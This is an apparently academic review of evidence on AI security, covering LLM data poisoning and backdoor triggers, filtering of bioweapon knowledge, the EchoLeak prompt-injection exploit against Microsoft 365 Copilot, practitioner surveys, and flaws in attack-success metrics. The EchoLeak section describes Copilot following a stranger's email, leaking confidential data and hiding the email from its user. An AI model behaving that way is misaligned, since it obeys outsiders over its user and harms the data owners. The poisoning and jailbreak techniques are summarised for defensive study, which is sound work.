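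Poisoning 0.001% of the training data had a modest effect, but one that is hard to notice. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard language benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would not have detected the poisoning.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. If 100 out of 1,000 answers were harmful, it would catch 92, miss 8 and wrongly flag about 21 others. The screen works outside the model, so it protects patients but leaves the model as poisoned as before.

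### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also remove genuine documents that would be useful to an attacker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals with little further training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage, and those it classified as harmless were kept. This reduced the share removed from that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

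O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of sensitive biology with an existing set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the four options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general ability, which covered other knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

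The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to disable one of these safeguards, circuit breaking, but had no effect on the filtered models. Filtering did less well against an attack that directly altered the models' internal values, at least on the multiple-choice version of the test.

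An attacker could easily go beyond 10,000 steps, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding suitable text to be the larger obstacle. They note that the dataset and test they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtered models answered sensitive questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An agent that can search the web may therefore regain much of the information the filter removed, though its user could also search the web directly.

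Removing harmful text from training data seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of those documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. Their own evidence covers one subject and one model size. They also didn't train the models to hold conversations, so it's unclear how a chatbot built from them would behave.

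### What a developer or buyer can check

Provenance records are the most straightforward check. Hashes can show that files haven't changed, and a log of sources can show which ones accept text from strangers. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive copies of a page to find new comments. Provenance records are most useful to the developer, because a buyer has to trust that they are complete.

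Poisoned text is harder to filter out than dangerous facts. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, a filter has to catch more than 90% of the poisoned documents when an attacker plants 2,500, and more than 99% when the attacker plants 25,000. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so they were not detecting the poison.

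Attackers can also make poison harder to recognise. Hu and colleagues tried documents that imitated conversations with an agent and less suspicious-looking documents that described the planted behaviour in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger, the prose worked on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model and the imitation conversations on 3.2%. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* a poisoning method that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They recommend inspecting the trained model as well as the data.

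Ordinary testing of the model cannot replace such an inspection. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on another set of tasks without the trigger. At that highest rate, the command would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 such tasks, but the tester would still have to notice it.

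Backdoor scanners look for more specific signs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that use a model's internals and a small set of clean examples to detect a poisoned model or to identify inputs that contain a trigger. Researchers measure a scanner's error rates on backdoors they planted themselves, so the rates may not hold against an attacker who knows how the scanner works. Even when error rates are low, most alarms can be false if poisoned models are rare. For example, if one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner detects 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, about 98% of its alarms are false. A clean result also doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor, given the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

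A developer who uses Levine and Feizi's voting method does not need to detect poisoned training data, though the method's guarantees for colour photographs are weak.

### What clean data leaves in place

Some weaknesses don't come from faults in the training data. An ordinary image classifier is easy to fool even if nobody has tampered with its training photographs, and adversarial training on the same photographs makes it much more robust. Prompt injection doesn't require poisoned data either. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes it as often a more pressing risk than poisoning for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

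The data hypothesis therefore explains particular weaknesses but not security in general. Keeping planted documents out of the training data prevents the backdoors they would have created, and removing dangerous facts limits what a jailbreak can extract, but neither makes a model better at ignoring instructions in a stranger's email.

Improving one aspect of data quality can also worsen another. Doubling the amount of web text or images may make a model somewhat more robust to adversarial examples, but it also brings in more sources that strangers can edit. If the number of documents needed for a backdoor doesn't grow with the dataset, an attacker gets more places to plant them without having to do more work.

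## Records of deployed systems and studies of development practice

Experiments can show how an AI system could fail, but not how often attackers cause failures in practice. Records of flaws and attacks in deployed products may help estimate this. They are also a natural place to look for the effects of secure development, the third supposed cause of intrinsic security, because laboratory experiments rarely compare engineering teams.

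Only cases in which an AI system was the target are relevant here. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email is attacking a person, so the case doesn't show how well the chatbot resists attack. It also helps to count flaws, which are weaknesses that someone could exploit, separately from incidents, in which someone exploited one.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of a company that sells AI security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending the worker a single email. The worker didn't have to click anything; the attack worked when they later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. In Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*,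 Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" because text from outside the worker's company causes the model to misuse data from inside it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the failures one by one. The last column below applies the distinction between the system itself and the safeguards around it:

| Component | What went wrong | Part of the system or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
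| Filter for planted instructions | Missed instructions that read like a request to a human | safeguard |
| Retrieval of documents | Put a stranger's email in the same prompt as internal files | system |
| Language model | Followed the email and put confidential data into a web address | system |
| Filter for outside links | Recognised one way of writing a link but not another | safeguard |
| Chat window | Loaded an image from that address automatically, which sent the data out | system |
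| List of approved websites | Included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses | safeguard |

The researchers worked out how to pass each safeguard and combined the methods into one attack, so an estimate that assumed the safeguards failed independently would have been far too optimistic. Under that assumption, three safeguards that each stopped 90% of attacks would let only one attack in 1,000 past all of them. Of the three failures in the system itself, the model's obedience was a weakness in the model, while retrieving outside emails alongside internal files and loading images automatically were ordinary design decisions. Nobody has suggested that poisoned training data played a part.

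Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and finished them in May on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes the kinds of links and embedded images involved from incoming outside content. They also say Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages from Copilot in some situations. These changes limit what reaches the model but don't make it better at ignoring instructions from outsiders. Designs such as CaMeL limit the harm when a model follows such instructions.

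Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to extract data from a production system. Aim Labs demonstrated the leak, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The attack also had precedents. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. He attributes them all to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot, from February 2024. That attack also began with an email and ended with data in a link, though the user had to click on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, after about five months, but the fix evidently didn't prevent EchoLeak, which took about four months to repair.

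### Reported flaws and real attacks

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public system for numbering software vulnerabilities. The copy of the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation. It gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

The entry shows why counts of AI vulnerabilities are hard to interpret. It lists EchoLeak under a broad category of injection flaws that also covers ordinary software, so a researcher who counted only flaws in an AI-specific category would miss it. It gives no version number, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers don't choose a version. An outsider therefore can't test the faulty system or check whether anyone exploited it. A victim might not have noticed the attack either, since it included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the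 email, and the leak would have looked like a broken image.

The number of reported flaws also depends on how hard people looked. Suppose a program contains V flaws, and each hour of searching has a small chance c of finding any given flaw. After h hours, the expected number of reports is

V (1 − e^(−ch))

If c is 0.1%, a program with 20 flaws that researchers search for 2,000 hours will produce about 17 reports. A program with 100 flaws that they search for only 100 hours will produce about 10. Someone who chose the program with fewer reports would therefore pick the less secure one, which has five times as many flaws. Popular products, open-source code and companies that pay for reports all attract more searching.

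The same problem affects records of machine-learning libraries and shared model files. Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch have the same kinds of flaws as other software, and some model file formats can run code when a user opens the file. A rise in reported library flaws or malicious files could come from more careful scanning, and a library may have no reported flaws because no one has looked for them.

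A different weakness of attack collections is that many of the attackers meant no harm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked products in use without malice, and it was unclear who would want to carry out the same attack for real. In others, a successful attack wouldn't have given a realistic attacker what they wanted. Such cases are good evidence that a product was vulnerable, but not of how often criminals attack it.

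Prompt injection may be an exception to the scarcity of real attacks. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites a statement by Microsoft's security response team that injection through outside content is among the most common techniques in real incidents. Microsoft is well placed to know because it receives reports about some of the most widely used AI products. However, its "incidents" may include flaws that researchers reported, such as EchoLeak, as well as attacks on customers. The records are much stronger evidence that products vulnerable to injection are common than that criminals often exploit them.

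### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organizations about attacks on AI systems. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. None of the 28 were startups, and most operated in the United States or Europe.

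Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems (the paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28). Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that the major machine-learning libraries had already been tested against adversarial attacks, and some organizations that rented models expected the supplier to handle security.

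Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would harm each organization most. Ten answers were data poisoning, six were model theft and only two were adversarial examples, the focus of much of the research on image classifiers. Nobody chose flaws in software dependencies. The published answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organizations could choose only one, so small differences between the counts mean little. The answers measure what people feared, not what had happened to them. The researchers suggest that poisoning ranked first partly because of the publicity around Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages.

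Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about actual experience. They collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries, and 24 of them (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system. The researchers then asked for a short description of what had happened:

| Description given | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attack on the machine learning itself | 5 |
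| Data breach, probably unrelated to the machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary attack, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| No description, or too vague to classify | 9 |

Even the figure in the first row may be too high. Two of the five replies concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A third described job applicants who flooded a recruitment system with applications to improve their chances. The other two described poisoning. In one, employees of a partner company who felt threatened by automation had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. They were insiders with legitimate access, so a filter on public web data wouldn't stop them.

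Five out of 139 is 3.6%, but even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited from their own networks and online communities. The survey also counts people who had noticed an attack, without recording how many systems they ran or for how long, so it can't be used to calculate a yearly rate per system. It predates the wide use of agents that read email and browse the web, so its results are a poor guide to prompt injection.

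Stated concern is even weaker evidence. Grosse and colleagues included an attack they made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. People who knew more about attacks on machine learning also worried more, so concern could rise because people are better trained, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Those who dismissed poisoning or adversarial examples most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the relevant data. Many may have been right about their own systems, although the labelling case shows that an insider can do the same damage.

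*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) extends this research with new interviews. It aims to test whether practitioners' concern depends on their background, whether company policies cover attacks on machine learning, and how strongly time and money affect the adoption of security practices.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many of the strongest attacks on classifiers require the attacker to compute gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, for evidence that criminals do this. They found no incident that came from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation.

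They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, human experts had to check roughly 9,000 phishing pages that the system could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers found decades-old evasion techniques in a small number of the others. Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

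This sample would miss very successful attacks, because the researchers looked at pages on which the detector was unsure. A very successful attack would make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, so the page would never reach the human experts. The study therefore shows that simple methods can cause problems for a working detector, but leaves open whether some attackers use better ones. The researchers write "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients.

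Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack program. Query counts, which many automated tests use to measure an attack's difficulty, can therefore be a poor guide to how long an attack takes a person. The researchers also found that only three of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences gave a cost in money, and none of them measured the human effort.

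*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that real attackers can't see a network intrusion detector's internals or query it freely, so simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the more practical threat. For such systems, robust accuracy against a gradient attack may matter less than how well the model handles unfamiliar inputs. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, whose internals attackers can see.

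### What secure development asks for

Guidance on secure development is meant to help developers remove weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The risk analysis by McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute lists 78 risks for designers to consider, most of them associated with particular parts of a generic machine-learning system, from the raw data to the model's outputs. More recent documents set out tasks that address similar concerns.

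The US standards agency NIST published one such document, SP 800-218A, in 2024. It extends the agency's general framework for secure software with tasks for AI models, such as checking the integrity of training data and restricting access to model weights. It covers a system's development but not its later operation. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. The European standards body ETSI has since issued EN 304 223, a European Standard that builds on the UK code.

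Together, these documents ask for roughly the following:

| Stage | What developers should do | Main weaknesses it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Write a threat model and limit the data and tools the system can reach | prompt injection, excessive access |
| Data collection | Record where data came from and check it for tampering | poisoning and backdoors |
| Training and building | Protect code and model weights, and check outside libraries and models | theft, flaws in software and suppliers' models |
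| Testing | Attack the system before release and fix what testers find | jailbreaks, adversarial examples, ordinary bugs |
| Operation | Keep logs, watch for unusual behaviour and repair flaws | new attacks |
| Disposal | Delete data and models securely | leakage of private data |

In the EchoLeak case, a threat model for Copilot might have flagged the combination of strangers' emails and confidential files, and a more thorough test might have found the second way of writing a link. But a developer could complete every task in the table and still release a model that follows planted instructions, since the best available training only reduces that weakness. Most of the guidance specifies what a team must do but sets no maximum attack success rate.

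The documents from NIST, the UK government and ETSI are voluntary, though a customer can require them in a contract. Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no required level of robust accuracy. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether the law has made these systems harder to attack.

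In 2020, organizations lacked a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning like the one that defenders of ordinary software use. Kumar and colleagues called for one, and MITRE ATLAS now serves that purpose. They also called for coding guidance specific to machine learning, automatic checks before release, and plans for investigating and repairing a model after an attack.

### Whether secure development works

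The best-known success comes from ordinary software. In 2001 the CodeRed worm spread through Microsoft's web servers because of a single-line programming error. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, an effort that grew into its Security Development Lifecycle. Kumar and colleagues report that reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's SQL Server database.

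The 91% fall is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the comparison has no control group. The later versions differed from the earlier ones in many ways, and a product with fewer users may attract fewer people looking for flaws. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect across many independent projects.

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, studied packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of reusable code for JavaScript and Python. They used OpenSSF Scorecard, a program that inspects a project's public code, rates practices such as second-person review of each change on a scale from 0 to 10, and combines the ratings into a weighted average. They expected packages with higher averages to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but each additional point was associated with about 0.5 more. The score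 explained only 4% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities.

One explanation is that good practices help people find flaws. Another is that popular packages tend to have both better practices and more people testing them. The packages in the study averaged 72 million downloads. The choice of packages also limits the result. Zahan and colleagues began with data on more than 950,000 packages but kept only the 2,422 with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study excluded any package that good practice had kept free of known flaws.

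Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the research with a better design and got the opposite result:

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 from npm and PyPI | 146,951 from npm |
| Packages with no known flaws | left out | included |
| Flaws counted | all ever reported in the package | those still open, including flaws in code it depends on |
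| Adjustment for size, age and popularity | no | yes |
| A higher practice score went with | more flaws | fewer flaws |

Zahan and Williams also matched packages with high scores to similar packages with low scores, and the high-scoring ones again had fewer open flaws. The size of the difference is unclear. They interpret a regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each additional point, but in the type of model they used, such a coefficient would normally mean the expected number falls by about 75% for each point.

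Part of the link may also come from how Scorecard calculates its overall score, which Zahan and Williams describe as a weighted average of 18 checks. One of those checks lowers a project's score for unfixed vulnerabilities. If that check remained in the average, projects with many vulnerabilities would get lower scores even if security practices had no effect. For a project where eight of the other checks were missing or inconclusive, which is common in this dataset, going from no vulnerabilities to ten would lower the overall score by about 1.3 points. That is a large change when about 90% of projects score 3.6 or less.

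Most individual practices were associated with fewer open flaws, but code review was associated with more, which Zahan and Williams attribute to reviewers finding more. After matching, packages with higher overall scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable code from other projects, compared with an average of 1,085 days. Large, new and popular projects with good practices replaced it faster than similar projects without them, while small, old ones did so more slowly. The data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the practices came before the improvement. A team that cares about security may also both adopt the practices and write safer code for other reasons.

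We know of no comparable study of AI systems. The claim that secure development makes them harder to attack is therefore inferred from ordinary software, where the evidence is mixed. The inference is most reasonable for the ordinary software around a model, such as Copilot's link filter and its list of approved sites. It is much less certain for the model's behaviour, because reviewing code and updating libraries don't train a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources.

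Surveys of AI companies can't easily fill this gap. Grosse and colleagues found that organizations with more protective measures were more likely to have seen an attack, probably because attacks prompt companies to add protection. A simple comparison could therefore make good practice look harmful. A more useful study would record each team's practices before release, then run the same adaptive attacks on every team's systems with outside safeguards switched off. It would also have to separate the effects of practice from those of the base model, because many teams build on another company's model.

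## Can intrinsic security be one number?

A buyer comparing two AI systems would like a single number for how hard each one is to attack. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, describes a service called RiskRubric.ai that tries to provide something similar, a letter grade from A to F for each of more than 40 models. It grades them because security teams kept asking whether they could trust a model while engineers waited for approval. But Fortune (2026) reported that specialists haven't settled what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, or whether the measure should differ between uses.

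A useful number must meet four conditions. It should describe a defined property, such as resistance to a stated attacker. Testers should obtain it under comparable conditions for every system. It should be valid, so that a better score reflects better resistance to attack and not, say, a more lenient judge. And a different but equally reasonable choice in the calculation shouldn't change the ranking.

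RiskRubric.ai does not clearly meet the first condition. Its grade covers six areas, and the tests include more than 1,000 prompts for reliability and more than 200 for attacks. A model could presumably earn a better grade by becoming more reliable while staying just as easy to attack. Two hundred attack prompts also give an imprecise estimate, since a model that fails 10% of them could have a true failure rate from about 6% to 15%.

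### What a success rate estimates

Attack success rate is the most common candidate for a single number. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) asked when two such rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about future patients, for whom the percentages are only estimates. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

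An attack success rate is also an estimate of something else, namely the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model by three components:

- a criterion s for whether a response to a request counts as harmful
- a distribution D of the goals that attackers have
- conditions C, such as the attacker's access, resources and methods.

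If L is the system and the attacker makes one attempt at each goal, the quantity of interest is

α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ], with the request P drawn from D

Testers can't observe α directly. They use a judge in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D.

Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the true values of α would show which system is safer. The second, measurement validity, is that the reported rates estimate those values accurately. A larger test can't make up for failing either condition, because it reduces only the error due to chance. Using the same test on both systems isn't enough either, because if one developer trained its model on the published list of requests, the list no longer measures the same thing for both models.

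### How repeated attempts change the quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG, which searches for a string to add to the request, had a success rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which varies how randomly the model chooses its words, had a rate of 89%. But the experimenters took one response per request for GCG and 392 for Generation Exploitation (eight under each of 49 settings), and then judged the most promising of the 392. Even if a single response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

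1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The number of attempts could therefore account for the whole difference. They suggest that a fairer comparison would give GCG 392 attempts too, using strings from different stages of its search.

The experiment then took 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting, using two Llama 2 models. The success rate per attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the output became more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small value on others. A request with a 0.1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 49 attempts about 5% of the time, and one with a 3% chance does so about 78% of the time.

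A larger study compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. It gave each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unaltered request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, while sending them unaltered succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent each unaltered request 50 times with high randomness and got at least one successful response for 83% of requests. They used a different judge, so the 5-point difference from the best method means little. Most of the other methods scored below 60%, which suggests that much of their apparent success came from repeated attempts.

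### Requests that aren't harmful and judges that make mistakes

That study's list of 160 supposedly harmful requests also included ordinary questions, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the policy they were supposed to violate. One clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering an acceptable question isn't a weakness. Comparing success rates across categories has a similar problem, because the requests in one category may be easier to get answered than those in another.

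Judging errors can make equally secure systems look different. Suppose the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly marks a share FPR of the failures as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems truly succeed 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, while the figures for the second are 90% and 30%. A tester who knows these error rates can recover the true value:

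α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. But people have to label a sample of responses from each system separately, because the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both and doesn't reveal the problem.

In a published experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, changing the judge reversed which model appeared more secure. A judge based on fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model acting as judge gave 64% and 36%.

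These objections apply to rates and comparisons. A tester who gets a system to leak a confidential file has found a real weakness, even if no one can estimate how often the attack would work.

### A score computed from the model

An attack success rate depends on the attack, so some researchers have looked for a number that depends only on the model. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed one for image classifiers, called CLEVER. Like LipNeXt's certificates, it divides the gap between the classifier's scores for its chosen label and a rival label, g(x), by a limit L on how fast that gap can change near the image x. LipNeXt has a proven limit, whereas CLEVER estimates L from samples:

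CLEVER score = min( g(x) / estimated L, R )

Weng and colleagues sampled 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance R = 5 of the image and recorded the steepest slope in each batch. They then fitted a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the worst possible flood from a record of yearly floods. The upper end of the curve is their estimate of L, the steepest slope. If the gap is 2 and this estimate is 10, the score is 0.2.

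The score should never exceed the size of a change that fools the classifier. In one test on a small CIFAR-10 network, the results were consistent with this limit, with an average score of 0.072 and an average change of 0.195 needed by a strong attack. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the score was too high for 15% to 25% of images under the same attack, depending on the attacker's target label. Weng and colleagues say that the excess was fairly small, but it was much larger in their test on a simpler CIFAR-10 network. When the attacker aimed for that network's second choice of label, the average score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded with an average change of 0.262.

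A classifier can also get a high score without being robust, as Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Rounding every colour value hides the gradient from an attack, and it also causes CLEVER to find a slope of zero at almost every random point. The score then rises to its maximum, R, even though the classifier is about as easy to fool as before. CLEVER's theory excludes the jumps that rounding creates, but Goodfellow pointed out that it allows very steep ramps, which a random sample is almost as likely to miss. He cautioned against treating CLEVER's estimate of a bound as a proven bound.

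Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is for people who can see the whole model. These users can ignore the rounding step when calculating slopes, as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. Calculated this way on 100 ImageNet images, the score no longer rose with rounding. For the label the model ranked second, it averaged 0.102 with coarse rounding and 0.142 without rounding.

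The reply deals with rounding steps that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already accepted that the user could correct for those. His remaining objection was that a CLEVER score doesn't show when something less obvious flattens the slopes, as numerical rounding inside a network can. Weng and colleagues avoid one common cause by using the network's scores before they are converted into probabilities, but a user can't be sure there are no others. Even a perfect CLEVER score would cover only small changes to an input, as measured by one type of distance, so it couldn't represent a system's overall intrinsic security.

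### Adding complexity, stability and strategy

Kereopa-Yorke (2024), in *Quantifying AI Vulnerabilities*, aimed for a broader number by combining three indices. The complexity index is the length of the shortest program that could produce the system, divided by the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so he suggests using the size of a compressed copy. The stability index measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The third index uses a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone, and measures how far an attacker would have to deviate to upset it. The overall score is

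w₁ × complexity + w₂ × instability + w₃ × strategic robustness

where the weights add up to 1. ("Instability" is a clearer label for the second term, because higher values mean a less stable system.)

The formula's basic error is to add strategic robustness, which is supposed to be good, to complexity and instability, which are supposed to be bad. The total therefore has no consistent meaning, since a score could rise either because the system became harder to manipulate or because it became less stable.

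The units don't match either. The record image classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues has 366 million parameters, or about 12 billion bits at 32 bits each. If the file barely compresses, its complexity index is about 480,000, while the instability index is a logarithm and would normally be a small number. Unless the weights in the total corrected for this, the total would mostly measure file size. Size is a poor guide to security, since the complexity index would probably rate the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench above Madry and colleagues' slightly larger but far more robust one.

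Another problem with the suggested way to estimate strategic robustness is that it can't distinguish between systems at a Nash equilibrium. It measures the distance between each participant's strategy and that participant's best response to the others. At a Nash equilibrium, everyone is already using a best response, so the distance is zero for every system.

Kereopa-Yorke doesn't calculate the score for any system and leaves empirical validation to future work. He compares the aims of his method with those of existing ones, but doesn't test which better predicts successful attacks. A minimal test would score a set of models before attacking them, then check whether those with better scores were harder to break.

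### Severity scores for single flaws

The security industry already scores software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has developed a version for AI that also considers features of agents such as autonomy and tool use.

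These scores help a security team decide what to fix first, but they rate one flaw at a time. Experts can also disagree about them, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak.

No simple rule turns severity scores into a score for a whole system. Adding them makes ten minor flaws with a score of 3 each look about three times as bad as one critical flaw with a score of 9.8. Taking the highest score ignores the number of flaws. Both rules also give a perfect score to a system that nobody has examined, because it has no recorded flaws.

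This approach works especially badly for a model's tendency to obey planted instructions, because a company can fix one flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, without changing that tendency.

### The effort or money needed to break a system

Effort has the advantage of a natural unit. In 1993 Littlewood and colleagues proposed treating security somewhat like reliability. Engineers describe a machine's reliability by its average running time between failures, and the proposal was to describe a computer system's security by the effort an attacker spends before a breach.

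Jonsson and Olovsson tried this in an experiment published in 1997. Students attacked a working computer system and recorded the time they spent. The researchers distinguished a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks, and a final phase in which attackers have to invent new methods. They expected breaches to be rarer in the first and last phases. During the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted an exponential distribution, as a constant chance of success per hour would produce. This supports the simple formula for a test in which nobody finds a break, but only while attackers still have known methods to try.

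An average can still mislead a defender, who needs to know how soon the first attacker will succeed. Suppose one tester in ten breaks system C in an hour and the others need 200 hours, while everyone needs 100 hours to break system D. The average is about 180 hours for C and 100 for D, so C looks more secure. But if 20 people attack C independently, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one breaks it within an hour. The first to succeed may also publish the method, which everyone else can then use in minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's figures in expert hours are therefore incomplete without at least the tester's skill and the novelty of the attack.

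Schechter proposed measuring security with a market price. If a company offers $35,000 for a way to break its system and nobody claims the money, finding one probably costs the people who considered trying more than $35,000. The company can raise the offer until someone succeeds. The price measures different skills and methods in one unit, and a buyer can compare it with the value of what the system protects.

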